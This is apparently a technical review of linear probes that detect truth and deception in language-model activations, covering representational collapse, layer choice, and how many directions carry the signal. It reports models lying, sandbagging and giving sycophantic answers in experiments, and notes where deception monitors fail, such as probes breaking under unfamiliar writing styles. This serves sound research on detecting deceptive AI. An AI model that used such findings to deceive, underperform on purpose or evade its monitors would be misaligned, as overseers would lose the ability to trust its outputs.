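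Depth could have the same effect. If $d$ starts at three times $s$, and each layer halves $d$ but reduces $s$ by only a tenth, AUROC falls from above 0.999 to 0.90 after two layers, 0.66 after four and 0.55 after six. Whether real layers behave like this has to be measured. It can't be inferred from the representational collapse theorem, which concerns the distance between two nearly identical texts, not the spread among all the texts in a class.

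In the extreme case, the two class means are equal. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for removing a concept from representations, proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if this holds. The proof applies to every convex loss, including the log loss used in logistic regression. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at its average score for that class. If the class means are equal, the average scores are too, so guessing that score every time does at least as well as the probe.

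*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC is an exception because it measures ranking instead of loss. Suppose nine out of ten honest texts score 1, the tenth scores −9, and every deceptive text scores 0. Both classes average zero, but the honest text scores higher in 90% of honest-deceptive pairs. If both classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width, equal means imply an AUROC of 0.5.

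### Why one direction can be enough

The method in *LEACE* makes the class means equal while changing the representations as little as possible. For a label with two classes, it removes at most one direction. An example matrix with 4,096 directions could therefore keep 4,095 of them and still contain no information about the label that a linear probe could use.

A linear probe can also work perfectly after collapse. Suppose every honest text has the representation $c - u$ and every deceptive text has $c + u$, for fixed vectors $c$ and $u$, with $u$ nonzero. After subtracting the average, the matrix of representations has rank one, yet a probe with weights $u$ separates the classes perfectly. Collapse defeats a probe only if the remaining directions fail to separate the classes. This example doesn't show how many directions the deception signal occupies in practice.

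Image classifiers come close to this arrangement on their own. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven datasets and kept training after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Each image's last-layer vector converged to its class mean, while the class means moved toward equal distances from one another. With $C$ classes, the final arrangement has $C - 1$ directions, so with two classes it has only one.

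Papyan and colleagues track this neural collapse with $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. For two equally common classes, the trace equals $(s/d)^2$ along the difference of means. As the trace falls toward zero, the classes become easier to separate even though the representations use fewer directions.

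During this extra training, accuracy on new images rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. It fell in the other three, by up to 2.7 points on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The extra training may have helped for other reasons too, but neural collapse at least did not prevent the gains.

Whether collapse helps a probe depends on which classes the network learns. Papyan and colleagues trained their networks to predict class labels, while a language model learns to predict the next token. A model trained to classify texts by subject could collapse all texts about medicine onto one point, whether honest or deceptive. This would make it easier to probe for subject, but a probe for honesty would fail because it could no longer separate honest texts from deceptive ones.

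### Missing information and unreadable information

A probe can fail because the representation no longer contains the information, or because no weighted sum of its coordinates can extract it. Information theory limits what a network can do about missing information. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and the data processing inequality states that

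$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

for any function $t$. Each layer computes its token matrix from the one before, so the matrix as a whole cannot gain information about honesty with depth. A single row can, because attention brings in information from other tokens.

In exact arithmetic, collapse almost never removes the information completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts have different last-token representations with probability one. The squared distance between any two prompts' representations is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It cannot be zero everywhere, because some choice of weights gives the two prompts different representations. Random starting weights almost surely fall outside that set,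 and gradient descent does not move them into it. The proof covers standard models with a causal mask and smooth activation functions, after any finite amount of training.

They also looked for identical representations among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' representations was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance grew with prompt length at first and then levelled off.

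These results are compatible with the near-identical representations that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B, because prompts drawn from Wikipedia, web pages and code rarely differ by just one repeated token. In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the smallest distances, appended every possible next token to each one, and compared the resulting representations. But the two texts in each comparison end in different tokens, so the representational collapse theorem does not apply to them.

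Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still present. This is true of exact representations, but it is of limited help to a linear probe, because the slightest noise hides the difference between two vectors that differ only in the twentieth decimal place. The paper's recovery method also works very differently from a probe. It reconstructed 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, but it needed the vectors of all the tokens at one layer and ran the model on candidate tokens until one matched.

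What a probe can extract is a matter of usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve using $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest without $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only logistic probes, usable information measures how much a linear probe can learn about $Y$ from the representation.

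Computation can increase usable information. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original for someone with unlimited computing power, but an ordinary reader can use it only after decrypting it. This does not violate the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

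For example, suppose honest texts have the representations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and deceptive texts have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally often. The representation determines the label, so it contains one bit of information about the label. But both class means are (0, 0), so a linear probe can extract none of that information. If a feed-forward network adds the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate, which is 1 for honest texts and −1 for deceptive ones, a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly. A later layer could undo this change, so probe accuracy can rise and fall with depth while the total information stays the same.

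Crowding can also prevent a linear probe from reading information that is still present. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study a model that stores many features as directions, with at most $k$ of them active in any one text. The probe for one feature also responds to any other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to the probe's weights, and this interference acts as noise.

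When $k$ features are active at once, reading all the features with linear probes takes a number of dimensions roughly proportional to $k^2$, while a nonlinear decoder needs a number roughly proportional to $k$ (ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases). If collapse left a model with a number of dimensions between these two requirements, a nonlinear decoder could still recover all the features, but linear probes could not recover all of them. This result covers every feature at once and the worst combination of active ones, so a linear probe could still read a single feature, such as honesty, in far fewer dimensions.

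Training also influences which features a linear probe can read. According to *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, learning to predict the next token favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. Tests on small trained transformers and pre-trained language models supported this. This suggests that a probe can read honesty more easily if honesty often helps the model predict the next token.

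### Does effective rank predict probe accuracy?

Effective rank requires no labels, so it would be a convenient substitute for testing a probe. It works fairly well for some image models. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained 110 models with five methods that learn from unlabelled images. Within each method, linear classifiers generally performed better on representations with higher effective rank. Choosing training settings by effective rank alone, rather than with labels, lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

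Garrido and colleagues use the number of classes to explain why rank is linked to linear probe performance. A linear classifier cannot raise the rank of its input by more than one, so representations with too few directions cannot support many separate outputs. This limit disappears once the rank exceeds the number of classes. Their datasets include ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and iNaturalist, with 8,142, but a deception probe has only two. Their explanation therefore gives little reason to expect collapse to hurt a deception probe unless the rank becomes extremely low.

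Even for images, they describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient. On a dataset of car photographs, the most accurate model did not have the highest rank. They advise against using effective rank to compare training methods, because other properties of the representations also affect accuracy.

Thilak and colleagues replaced the ordinary covariance matrix with one that compares variation between classes to variation within them:

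$$\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_B\, \Sigma_W^{-1/2}.$$

Without labels, they treated each image as its own class, with altered copies of the image as its members. They then ranked a set of models by the effective rank of this matrix and used Kendall's tau to compare that order with the order by probe accuracy. Tau is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. When they varied the training settings of an image method called I-JEPA one at a time, their measure scored 0.82 and RankMe scored 0.58. When they varied the settings at random, the scores were almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.83. RankMe scored 0.90 in that second test when it also used the altered images, so some of the advantage may come from the images and not from the comparison of classes.

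For a deception probe with labelled texts and two equally common classes, the matrix has only one eigenvalue above zero, which equals $(d/s)^2$ for the best probe. The matrix's effective rank is therefore 1 however well the probe works, but the size of the eigenvalue determines AUROC in the bell-curve model.

A language model's effective rank can rise even as the model gets worse. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on eight repeated examples. Its prediction loss on other texts was 75% higher than that of a normally fine-tuned model, but its effective rank was 329, compared with 175. The variance had spread from the strongest direction into many weaker ones. Training at 15 times the normal learning rate also damaged the model but did not clearly change its effective rank, although RankMe fell when computed after subtracting the average vector.

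Wang computed these ranks from about 31,000 last-layer token vectors, so the matrix mixed differences within texts with differences between them. Prediction loss also doesn't measure probe accuracy. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports a looser link in 108 small language models. The effective rank of the matrix that turns final representations into token scores helped predict performance but did not determine it. Neither study trained a probe for truth or deception.

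## Does probe accuracy fall in the deeper layers?

Probe accuracy usually rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle of the network or somewhat later, and then levels off or falls slightly. Several studies found this late decline. It does not match the pattern rank collapse would produce, because by the usual measures the tokens of a text look most collapsed in the middle layers, where probes tend to work best.

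### General text classification

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying texts, clustering them and rating how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, a middle layer did better than the last. The average gain from using the best layer instead of the last ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points.

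Only ten of these tasks classify single texts. Many of the others compare vectors directly, so one strong but irrelevant direction can distort the result, whereas a trained probe can give that direction little weight. In a test closer to probing, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained a linear classifier at every layer of five models (Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B) on four multiple-choice datasets and a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. Accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network and then declined.

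Some of that decline could come from how they trained the probes. They trained each probe for a single pass over the data, with the same learning rate at every layer. But the length of the vectors changes greatly with depth, which affects how quickly a probe learns.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found no such decline. They trained linear classifiers on the last token's vector to detect toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. In most of their models, accuracy levelled off in the early-to-middle layers and stayed high to the end. So a late decline is common but not universal, even for similar tasks.

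### Truth and deception

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) trained truth probes at every layer of three chat models, with the weights compressed to 4 bits each to fit the models on a small graphics card. The probes classified true and false answers from existing benchmarks, which the models read but did not write. The table gives the linear probes' best AUROC and the depth at which it occurred.

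| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.914 at 41% | 0.904 at 50% | 0.915 at 68% |
| HaluEval (questions with supporting text) | 0.998 at 47% | 0.998 at 56% | 0.997 at 68% |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 at 53% | 0.960 at 44% | 0.921 at 71% |

Aiersilan's linear probes peaked between 41% and 71% of depth. The paper gives a wider range for the best layers, 40% to 90%, but that range comes from small nonlinear networks trained on the same vectors. Those networks never beat the linear probes by more than 0.01.

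Aiersilan also divided the distance between the average true and average false representations by the spread within each class. This is similar to the ratio $d/s$ that determines AUROC in the bell-curve model, but it counts spread in every direction, not only along the probe's weights. For Llama on TruthfulQA, the ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off in the second half of the network, so true and false answers did not converge there relative to the other differences between texts.

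In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models factual statements with an instruction to judge them honestly, an instruction to judge them deceptively, or neither. Their probes predicted the model's answer, "True" or "False", from the last token before it. In all three conditions, accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 (44% depth) in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of 42 (50%) in Gemma 2 9B. Both depths fall within the range in the table.

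However, the probes could reach high accuracy without detecting deception. If a model always gives the wrong answer when told to deceive, a probe for its answer is a truth probe with the signs of its weights reversed. We therefore cannot tell from high accuracy under the deceptive instruction whether the probe detects the truth of the statement or the answer the model is about to give.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two versions that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. They asked the models to argue for either the right or a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then trained a logistic regression on the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes did no better than chance in the early layers. Their accuracy peaked at about two-thirds of the model's depth and declined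 slightly after that.

Accuracy varied much more with model size than it declined in the late layers. Peak accuracy was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and about 90% in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Boxo and colleagues caution that a model arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be truly deceiving, and that their explicit prompts strongly influence the results.

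### Do the profiles of rank and accuracy match?

If a low-rank token matrix made texts harder to classify, accuracy should be high in the first layers, dip in the middle and recover toward the end. Roughly the reverse happens:

| Part of the network | Entropy of the token matrix | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First layers | High, then drops sharply | Low, but rising |
| Middle layers | Low | Highest |
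| Last layers | Recovers | Level or slightly lower |

Skean and colleagues found a strong inverse relationship between entropy and task performance across the layers of Pythia 410M. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier study of middle layers, reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and MMLU performance in Llama 3 8B.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that compression helps classification by discarding irrelevant detail. The match in depth is weak evidence for this, because they place the compressed phase between 20% and 85% of depth, a range that would include almost any peak near the middle. As explained earlier, the low entropy also comes mainly from one very long vector at the first token, which a last-token probe never uses. The comparison does show that a probe can work where measured entropy is low.

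In BERT and Mamba, middle layers also did better than the last layer on Skean and colleagues' tasks, even though BERT's token entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's stays fairly flat. Mamba processes text without attention, so attention cannot have caused the decline in its performance.

A different version of the collapse explanation fits the late decline better. Tokens after the first do seem to become more aligned in later layers, and differences between texts become concentrated in fewer directions. Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of last-token vectors from many texts, a related quantity that is roughly the number of independent features needed to describe how neighbouring vectors differ. It peaked between about layers 7 and 20 of 32 in most of their models, then fell. Yet probe accuracy on toxicity and sentiment stayed high in those models after this fall. The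 two measurements used different texts, but this is still direct evidence that a moderate loss of dimension need not hurt a linear probe.

Skean and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect that similar tokens within a text lead to similar texts, but their theorem does not support this once a step missing from the proof is included. They consider an idealised model in which every text's token vectors are either perpendicular or identical, and average the tokens of each text. They conclude that the resulting example matrix has higher entropy in the perpendicular case. But their definition of entropy divides by the total squared length of the vectors, and the proof leaves out this division. The averages point in random directions in both cases, and differ only in being shorter when the tokens are perpendicular. With the division included, $N$ texts have an entropy of about $\log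 N$ in both cases.

### Rank and accuracy on the same data

Few studies measure rank and probe accuracy on the same texts. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) does so for five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained linear probes to tell the two versions' representations apart. The probes used representations averaged over all the tokens of each text.

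In four of the models, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers. In the fifth, Pythia 1.4B, they reached 0.9997 at layer 23 of 24 and were almost as good at the last layer. The effective rank of the example matrix varied enormously:

| Model | Lowest effective rank | Highest effective rank | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.06 (layer 2) | 389 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.06 (layer 5) | 270 | 1.000 |
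| Pythia 1.4B | 2.6 (layer 5) | 260 | 0.9997 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94 | 234 | 1.000 |

Probes therefore worked almost perfectly in models whose example matrix came very close to rank one. This has a more ordinary explanation than the neural collapse seen in image classifiers, although it looks similar at first.

An average over tokens includes the first token and its massive activation. If that vector has length 1,000, it adds a vector of length 50 to the average for a 20-token text and one of length 25 for a 40-token text. Differences in text length then create large variation along a single direction, which could push the effective rank close to 1 even if the texts differ in many other ways. The depth of the rank collapse is also consistent with this explanation, because massive activations appear in the early layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, close relatives of the models in the table.

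Response length also barely predicted honesty. A classifier given only the length had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52. If length accounts for the strongest direction, the probe must have used weaker ones. Zolfaghari rescaled every coordinate before fitting the probe, which makes weak directions easier to use.

But the near-perfect scores may have little to do with honesty. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data that did not differ in honesty. Probes still told these copies apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward. Fine-tuning itself changes a model's activations, so a probe can score well by recognising which copy produced them.

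Zolfaghari found that the direction separating the control copies was nearly perpendicular to the one separating the honest and dishonest versions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. This is only partly reassuring because each pair of fine-tuned models may differ along its own direction. The honest and dishonest versions could therefore have a trace that the control pair does not share.

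The original models give a better idea of how well a probe can detect whether an answer is true, because only the answers differ, not the model. The best AUROC on these models was between 0.72 and 0.84. The fine-tuned probes also fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions, which suggests they depended heavily on wording.

### Do late layers specialise in the next token?

A rival explanation for the late decline is that the last layers prepare the model's next word, so information about sentiment or truth matters less there and information about particular words matters more.

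Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained probes and, on the same questions, also applied the model's own output step to each intermediate layer to see which answer it favoured. In the larger models, accuracy by this second method stayed flat until about halfway through the network and then rose sharply, while probe accuracy peaked in the middle and declined. Prediction of ordinary text also kept improving to the last layer. Intermediate layers might store information in a format that the output step cannot use, so they repeated the test on three models with a small trained translation step for each layer and found similar results.

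Other evidence supports this. Cheng and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to detect which words a sentence contains. The probes' accuracy dropped in the early layers but tended to rise again later, which they attribute to the model preparing its output. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) compared how well different layers predicted brain activity in language areas. In one model, layer 17 predicted it best, the same layer where the error in predicting the next token began to fall sharply.

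A simple example shows how this could lower probe accuracy without any collapse. Suppose that in a middle layer, deceptive texts score 1 on average and honest texts −1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. AUROC is 0.92. Later layers leave this difference alone but add information about the next word, which varies from text to text and adds an independent standard deviation of 1 to the scores. The total spread is now $\sqrt{2}$, and

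$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1) \approx 0.84.$$

The texts' representations are further apart in the late layer than in earlier layers, but the probe is less accurate. Retraining it on the late layer helps only if a different combination of coordinates contains the signal with less of the variation added since those earlier layers.

Image models offer a partial test of whether the training task explains where accuracy peaks, since some learn to predict the next piece of an image and others don't. Skean and colleagues examined five. In AIM, which predicts image patches in order, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in language models. In the other four, it rose all the way to the last layer. But two of those four learned to fill in hidden patches, much as BERT learned to fill in hidden words, and BERT's accuracy peaked before its last layer,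 so the training task alone does not explain every case.

Long and colleagues apply a similar idea to deception, suggesting that a model told to lie keeps the factual information and changes its choice of answer only in later layers. They acknowledge that their probes cannot prove this, and one of their results complicates it. They broke the representations down into many separate features and compared the feature averages under honest and deceptive instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, these averages diverged most sharply around layers 10 to 15, well before the late layers. The model may represent the instruction to deceive in those layers and act on it later, but these measurements do not separate the two steps.

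The idea that deeper layers specialise in predicting the next token explains more of the evidence than rank collapse does, because it accounts for both why probes get less accurate and why predictions improve. None of these experiments shows that this specialisation makes truth or deception probes less accurate.

### Combining layers

If different layers contain different evidence, using several should beat using one. The vector at layer $L$ is the token's starting vector plus the sum of all the changes so far:

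$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} (h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell).$$

A probe at one layer receives only this sum. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) instead gave a classifier the individual changes for every token and every layer. The classifier was an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, and it classified answers to questions as correct or incorrect.

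In Llama 3.1 8B, they trained it on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and tested it on eight other datasets. Its average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe at the middle layer. It also did better on average with each of the seven other training sets, though by less than one percentage point with one.

Most of the LSTM's advantage over the linear probe came from having many layers and tokens together, rather than from its nonlinearity or its millions of parameters. When Damirchi and colleagues restricted it to a single middle layer, its accuracy on new datasets fell to 70.4%, almost the same as the linear probe's. With all the layers but only the last token, it reached 73.7%.

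Using changes instead of the vectors themselves mattered less. In the same test, an LSTM trained on the original vectors did better than the one trained on changes, reaching 83.6%. When the training set was OpenBookQA, the LSTM trained on changes did better, at 76.8% against 69.9%. These results suggest that evidence about correctness is spread across the network and that any single layer contains only part of it, but they do not show that the deeper layers lose it.

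### Choosing the best layer

Many of the best results above come from trying every layer and reporting the highest score. This inflates the score if the researcher uses the test data to choose the layer. Aiersilan's models have 29 or 33 places to probe, counting the input vectors. Each test set has only about 80 answers, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03.

If all 33 layers had a true AUROC of 0.90 and their errors were independent, the highest measured value would be about 0.96 on average. Real errors are far from independent, because neighbouring layers are similar and all layers are tested on the same answers, so the highest value is inflated by less than this. The inflation could still exceed the gap between a middle layer and a late one.

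The position of the peak can be misleading too. On a fourth dataset, of simple generated statements, Aiersilan's probes scored almost perfectly at several layers. The best linear probe was at 61% of depth in Qwen and at the last layer in Llama, but the choice between tied layers was arbitrary. Accuracy at every layer, with margins of error, is more informative than the location of the peak.

Researchers can avoid the inflation by choosing the layer on separate validation data, or by fixing it in advance, as Damirchi and colleagues did for their main comparison. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) removes the choice altogether. Its method computes a score $s_\ell$ at every layer and combines them as

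$$s = c + \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell s_\ell,$$

where training sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$ along with the rest of the probe. The scores for each layer come from small nonlinear networks, but the same combination works with linear probes. A layer that contains little useful evidence can then receive a weight near zero, whether the cause is collapse, next-token information or something else.

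## How many dimensions carry the truth and deception signals?

Published estimates of the number of dimensions range from one to nearly a hundred, depending on how researchers count them. The number matters because collapse leaves representations with fewer usable directions. A probe may still work after heavy compression if one strong direction separates honest texts from deceptive ones, but compression may destroy most of a signal that is spread across many weak directions.

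Suppose honest and deceptive texts differ along several uncorrelated directions, and direction $i$ has the signal-to-noise ratio $d_i/s_i$. The best probe combines them all, and the squared ratios add up:

$$\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{d_i}{s_i}\right)^2.$$

A probe that uses 25 directions, each with a ratio of 0.2, has an AUROC of 0.92, the same as a probe that uses a single direction with a ratio of 1. Any one of the 25 gives only 0.61 by itself, and if noise hides all but five of them, AUROC falls to 0.74. Losing one of the 25 barely lowers AUROC, but losing the single strong direction would leave the probe at chance.

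The number of informative directions matters, and so does how much representations vary along them, because rounding and added noise damage low-variance directions first.

### Counting directions by removing them

A linear probe always uses one direction, given by its weights $w$. To look for others, researchers remove that direction and train again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this method as iterative null-space projection:

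1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label, which gives the weights $w$.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along $w$, replacing $x$ with $x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\,w$. The old classifier now gives every text the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left. Its weights are perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing, and count the rounds.

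Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender information from word vectors. Before the removal, a linear classifier could tell the 7,500 most male-associated words from the 7,500 most female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

Boxo and colleagues applied the method to their deception probes and counted about 20 directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 2.5 14B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

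Larger models also have longer vectors, which allow more small, accidental differences between the classes. With enough coordinates, a classifier can separate even randomly labelled training texts. A comparison run with shuffled labels would show how many rounds result from these accidental differences, but Boxo and colleagues don't report one.

### Separate features or redundancy?

Even a perfectly measured count would not be a count of separate features. Suppose the average deceptive text is at (1, 1) and the average honest text at (−1, −1). The two coordinates have independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 3 on the second. The classes differ along only one line, but the best probe gives the noisier coordinate a ninth of the weight, so its weights point in a different direction from that line. Removing the probe's direction therefore leaves some of the difference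 behind:

| Direction removed | AUROC of the best remaining probe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| The best probe's weights, (1, 1/9) | 0.66 |
| The difference of class means, (1, 1) | 0.50 |

Null-space projection would count two directions here, although removing one is enough.

The same thing happens with real vectors. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the gender experiment but projected out the difference between the class means. One projection did what had taken null-space projection 10 to 15 rounds. They attribute the extra rounds to the support vector machine used as the classifier, whose weights depend mainly on points near the border between the classes. Its direction can miss much of the difference between the bulk of the two classes.

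This agrees with the result in *LEACE* that, with two classes, removing one direction is enough to defeat every linear probe. By that standard, the deception signal has one dimension in both the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models. The count applies only to linear probes. A nonlinear probe can still use differences in how widely the two classes spread, so *MANCE* (2026), a later method for erasing concepts, removes two more directions.

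The higher counts are evidence of redundancy, since a new probe can still find some signal after many earlier directions have been removed. But perpendicular weights do not guarantee independent evidence. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because the higher-variance coordinate dominates both.

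Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure of similarity that takes this into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test texts. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it predicted how well a probe trained on one kind of statement would work on another almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$). Ordinary cosine similarity did much worse ($R^2 = 0.56$). Their data had an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192 coordinates, so most directions contained very little variation. Two probes can differ greatly along those directions and still rank the texts in nearly the same order.

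### How many strong directions does a probe need?

Another way to count the dimensions is to start with the strongest directions and add more until a probe works. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Keeping only the first few directly tests compression, because it discards the weaker directions.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran this test on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The models answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, and the probes used the last token of the response. A summary on the site Paper Notes gives the AUROC for each model:

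| Components kept | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Kumar takes the low scores in the top row as evidence against a single deception direction. The scores show that deception isn't the strongest source of variation, but a single direction elsewhere can still work well, since an ordinary probe on the full vectors is also a single direction and scored at least 0.998. In the bell-curve model, the strongest component of the 27B model accounts for only about 4% of the top five components' combined squared signal-to-noise ratio.

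The row for five components is more informative about collapse, since it shows that the probes still worked well when only five directions remained. Kumar also tested for a statistically significant deception subspace within each type of deception and found none, so the signal seems to combine components that are individually too weak to stand out.

The probes may have detected the instruction to lie instead of the lie. According to the Paper Notes summary, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. An instruction at the start of the prompt could easily produce a stronger and simpler difference than a lie the model chose to tell.

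The same probes failed when the models wrote in unfamiliar styles, such as pirate speech or sarcasm. Average AUROC over eight styles fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, and the scores rose to 0.979 and 0.983. A linear probe could therefore extract the signal from text in these styles, but the original probes had learned a direction that worked only for plain text.

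A few strong components are less useful when a probe has to detect a kind of deception it wasn't trained on. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and evaluated them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and on two insider-trading tests. The table omits one of the insider-trading tests because the original probe already did well on it.

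They computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play data, then built a small subset by repeatedly adding the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples of the new deception. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data.

| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe, about 15 selected components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
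| Probe trained on the new deception, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A role-play probe that used the same number of components, but chose those with the most variance, did much worse on both tests. The signal that transferred was therefore in the top 100 directions, but mostly not in the few with the most variance. If a layer kept only its 15 highest-variance directions, a role-play probe might still detect role-play but miss the other lies.

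The selected sets' performance is an upper bound on what role-play data alone can achieve, because labelled examples of the new deception guided the selection. Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components without those labels. They asked a language model to describe each component from its highest- and lowest-scoring texts and to judge how well the contrast would generalise. The 19 components it rated highest gave an AUROC of 0.881 on the insider-trading report but only 0.662 on sandbagging. All these results come from one layer of one model, with one training dataset.

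### General and domain-specific directions

Different kinds of falsehood may also use different directions. Ying and colleagues wrote or adapted definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, both true and false. They added sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and several other deception datasets. A probe trained on one of the five statement types worked well on the other four but almost failed on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a general direction did exist.

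They adapted null-space projection to separate the general directions from the specialised ones. They trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction and repeated this to obtain five general directions. The strongest direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. Next they removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally they trained probes on each domain alone. These probes remained accurate in their own domain but were close to chance in the others.

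The researchers chose the number of directions at each stage, and null-space projection can split one difference into several, so the experiment does not establish that a model has exactly five general truth directions. It provides stronger evidence that directions of both kinds exist in the same representations. Ying and colleagues also found intermediate cases. After they used LEACE to erase one type of truth, probes trained on the remaining types still transferred to some domains but failed on others.

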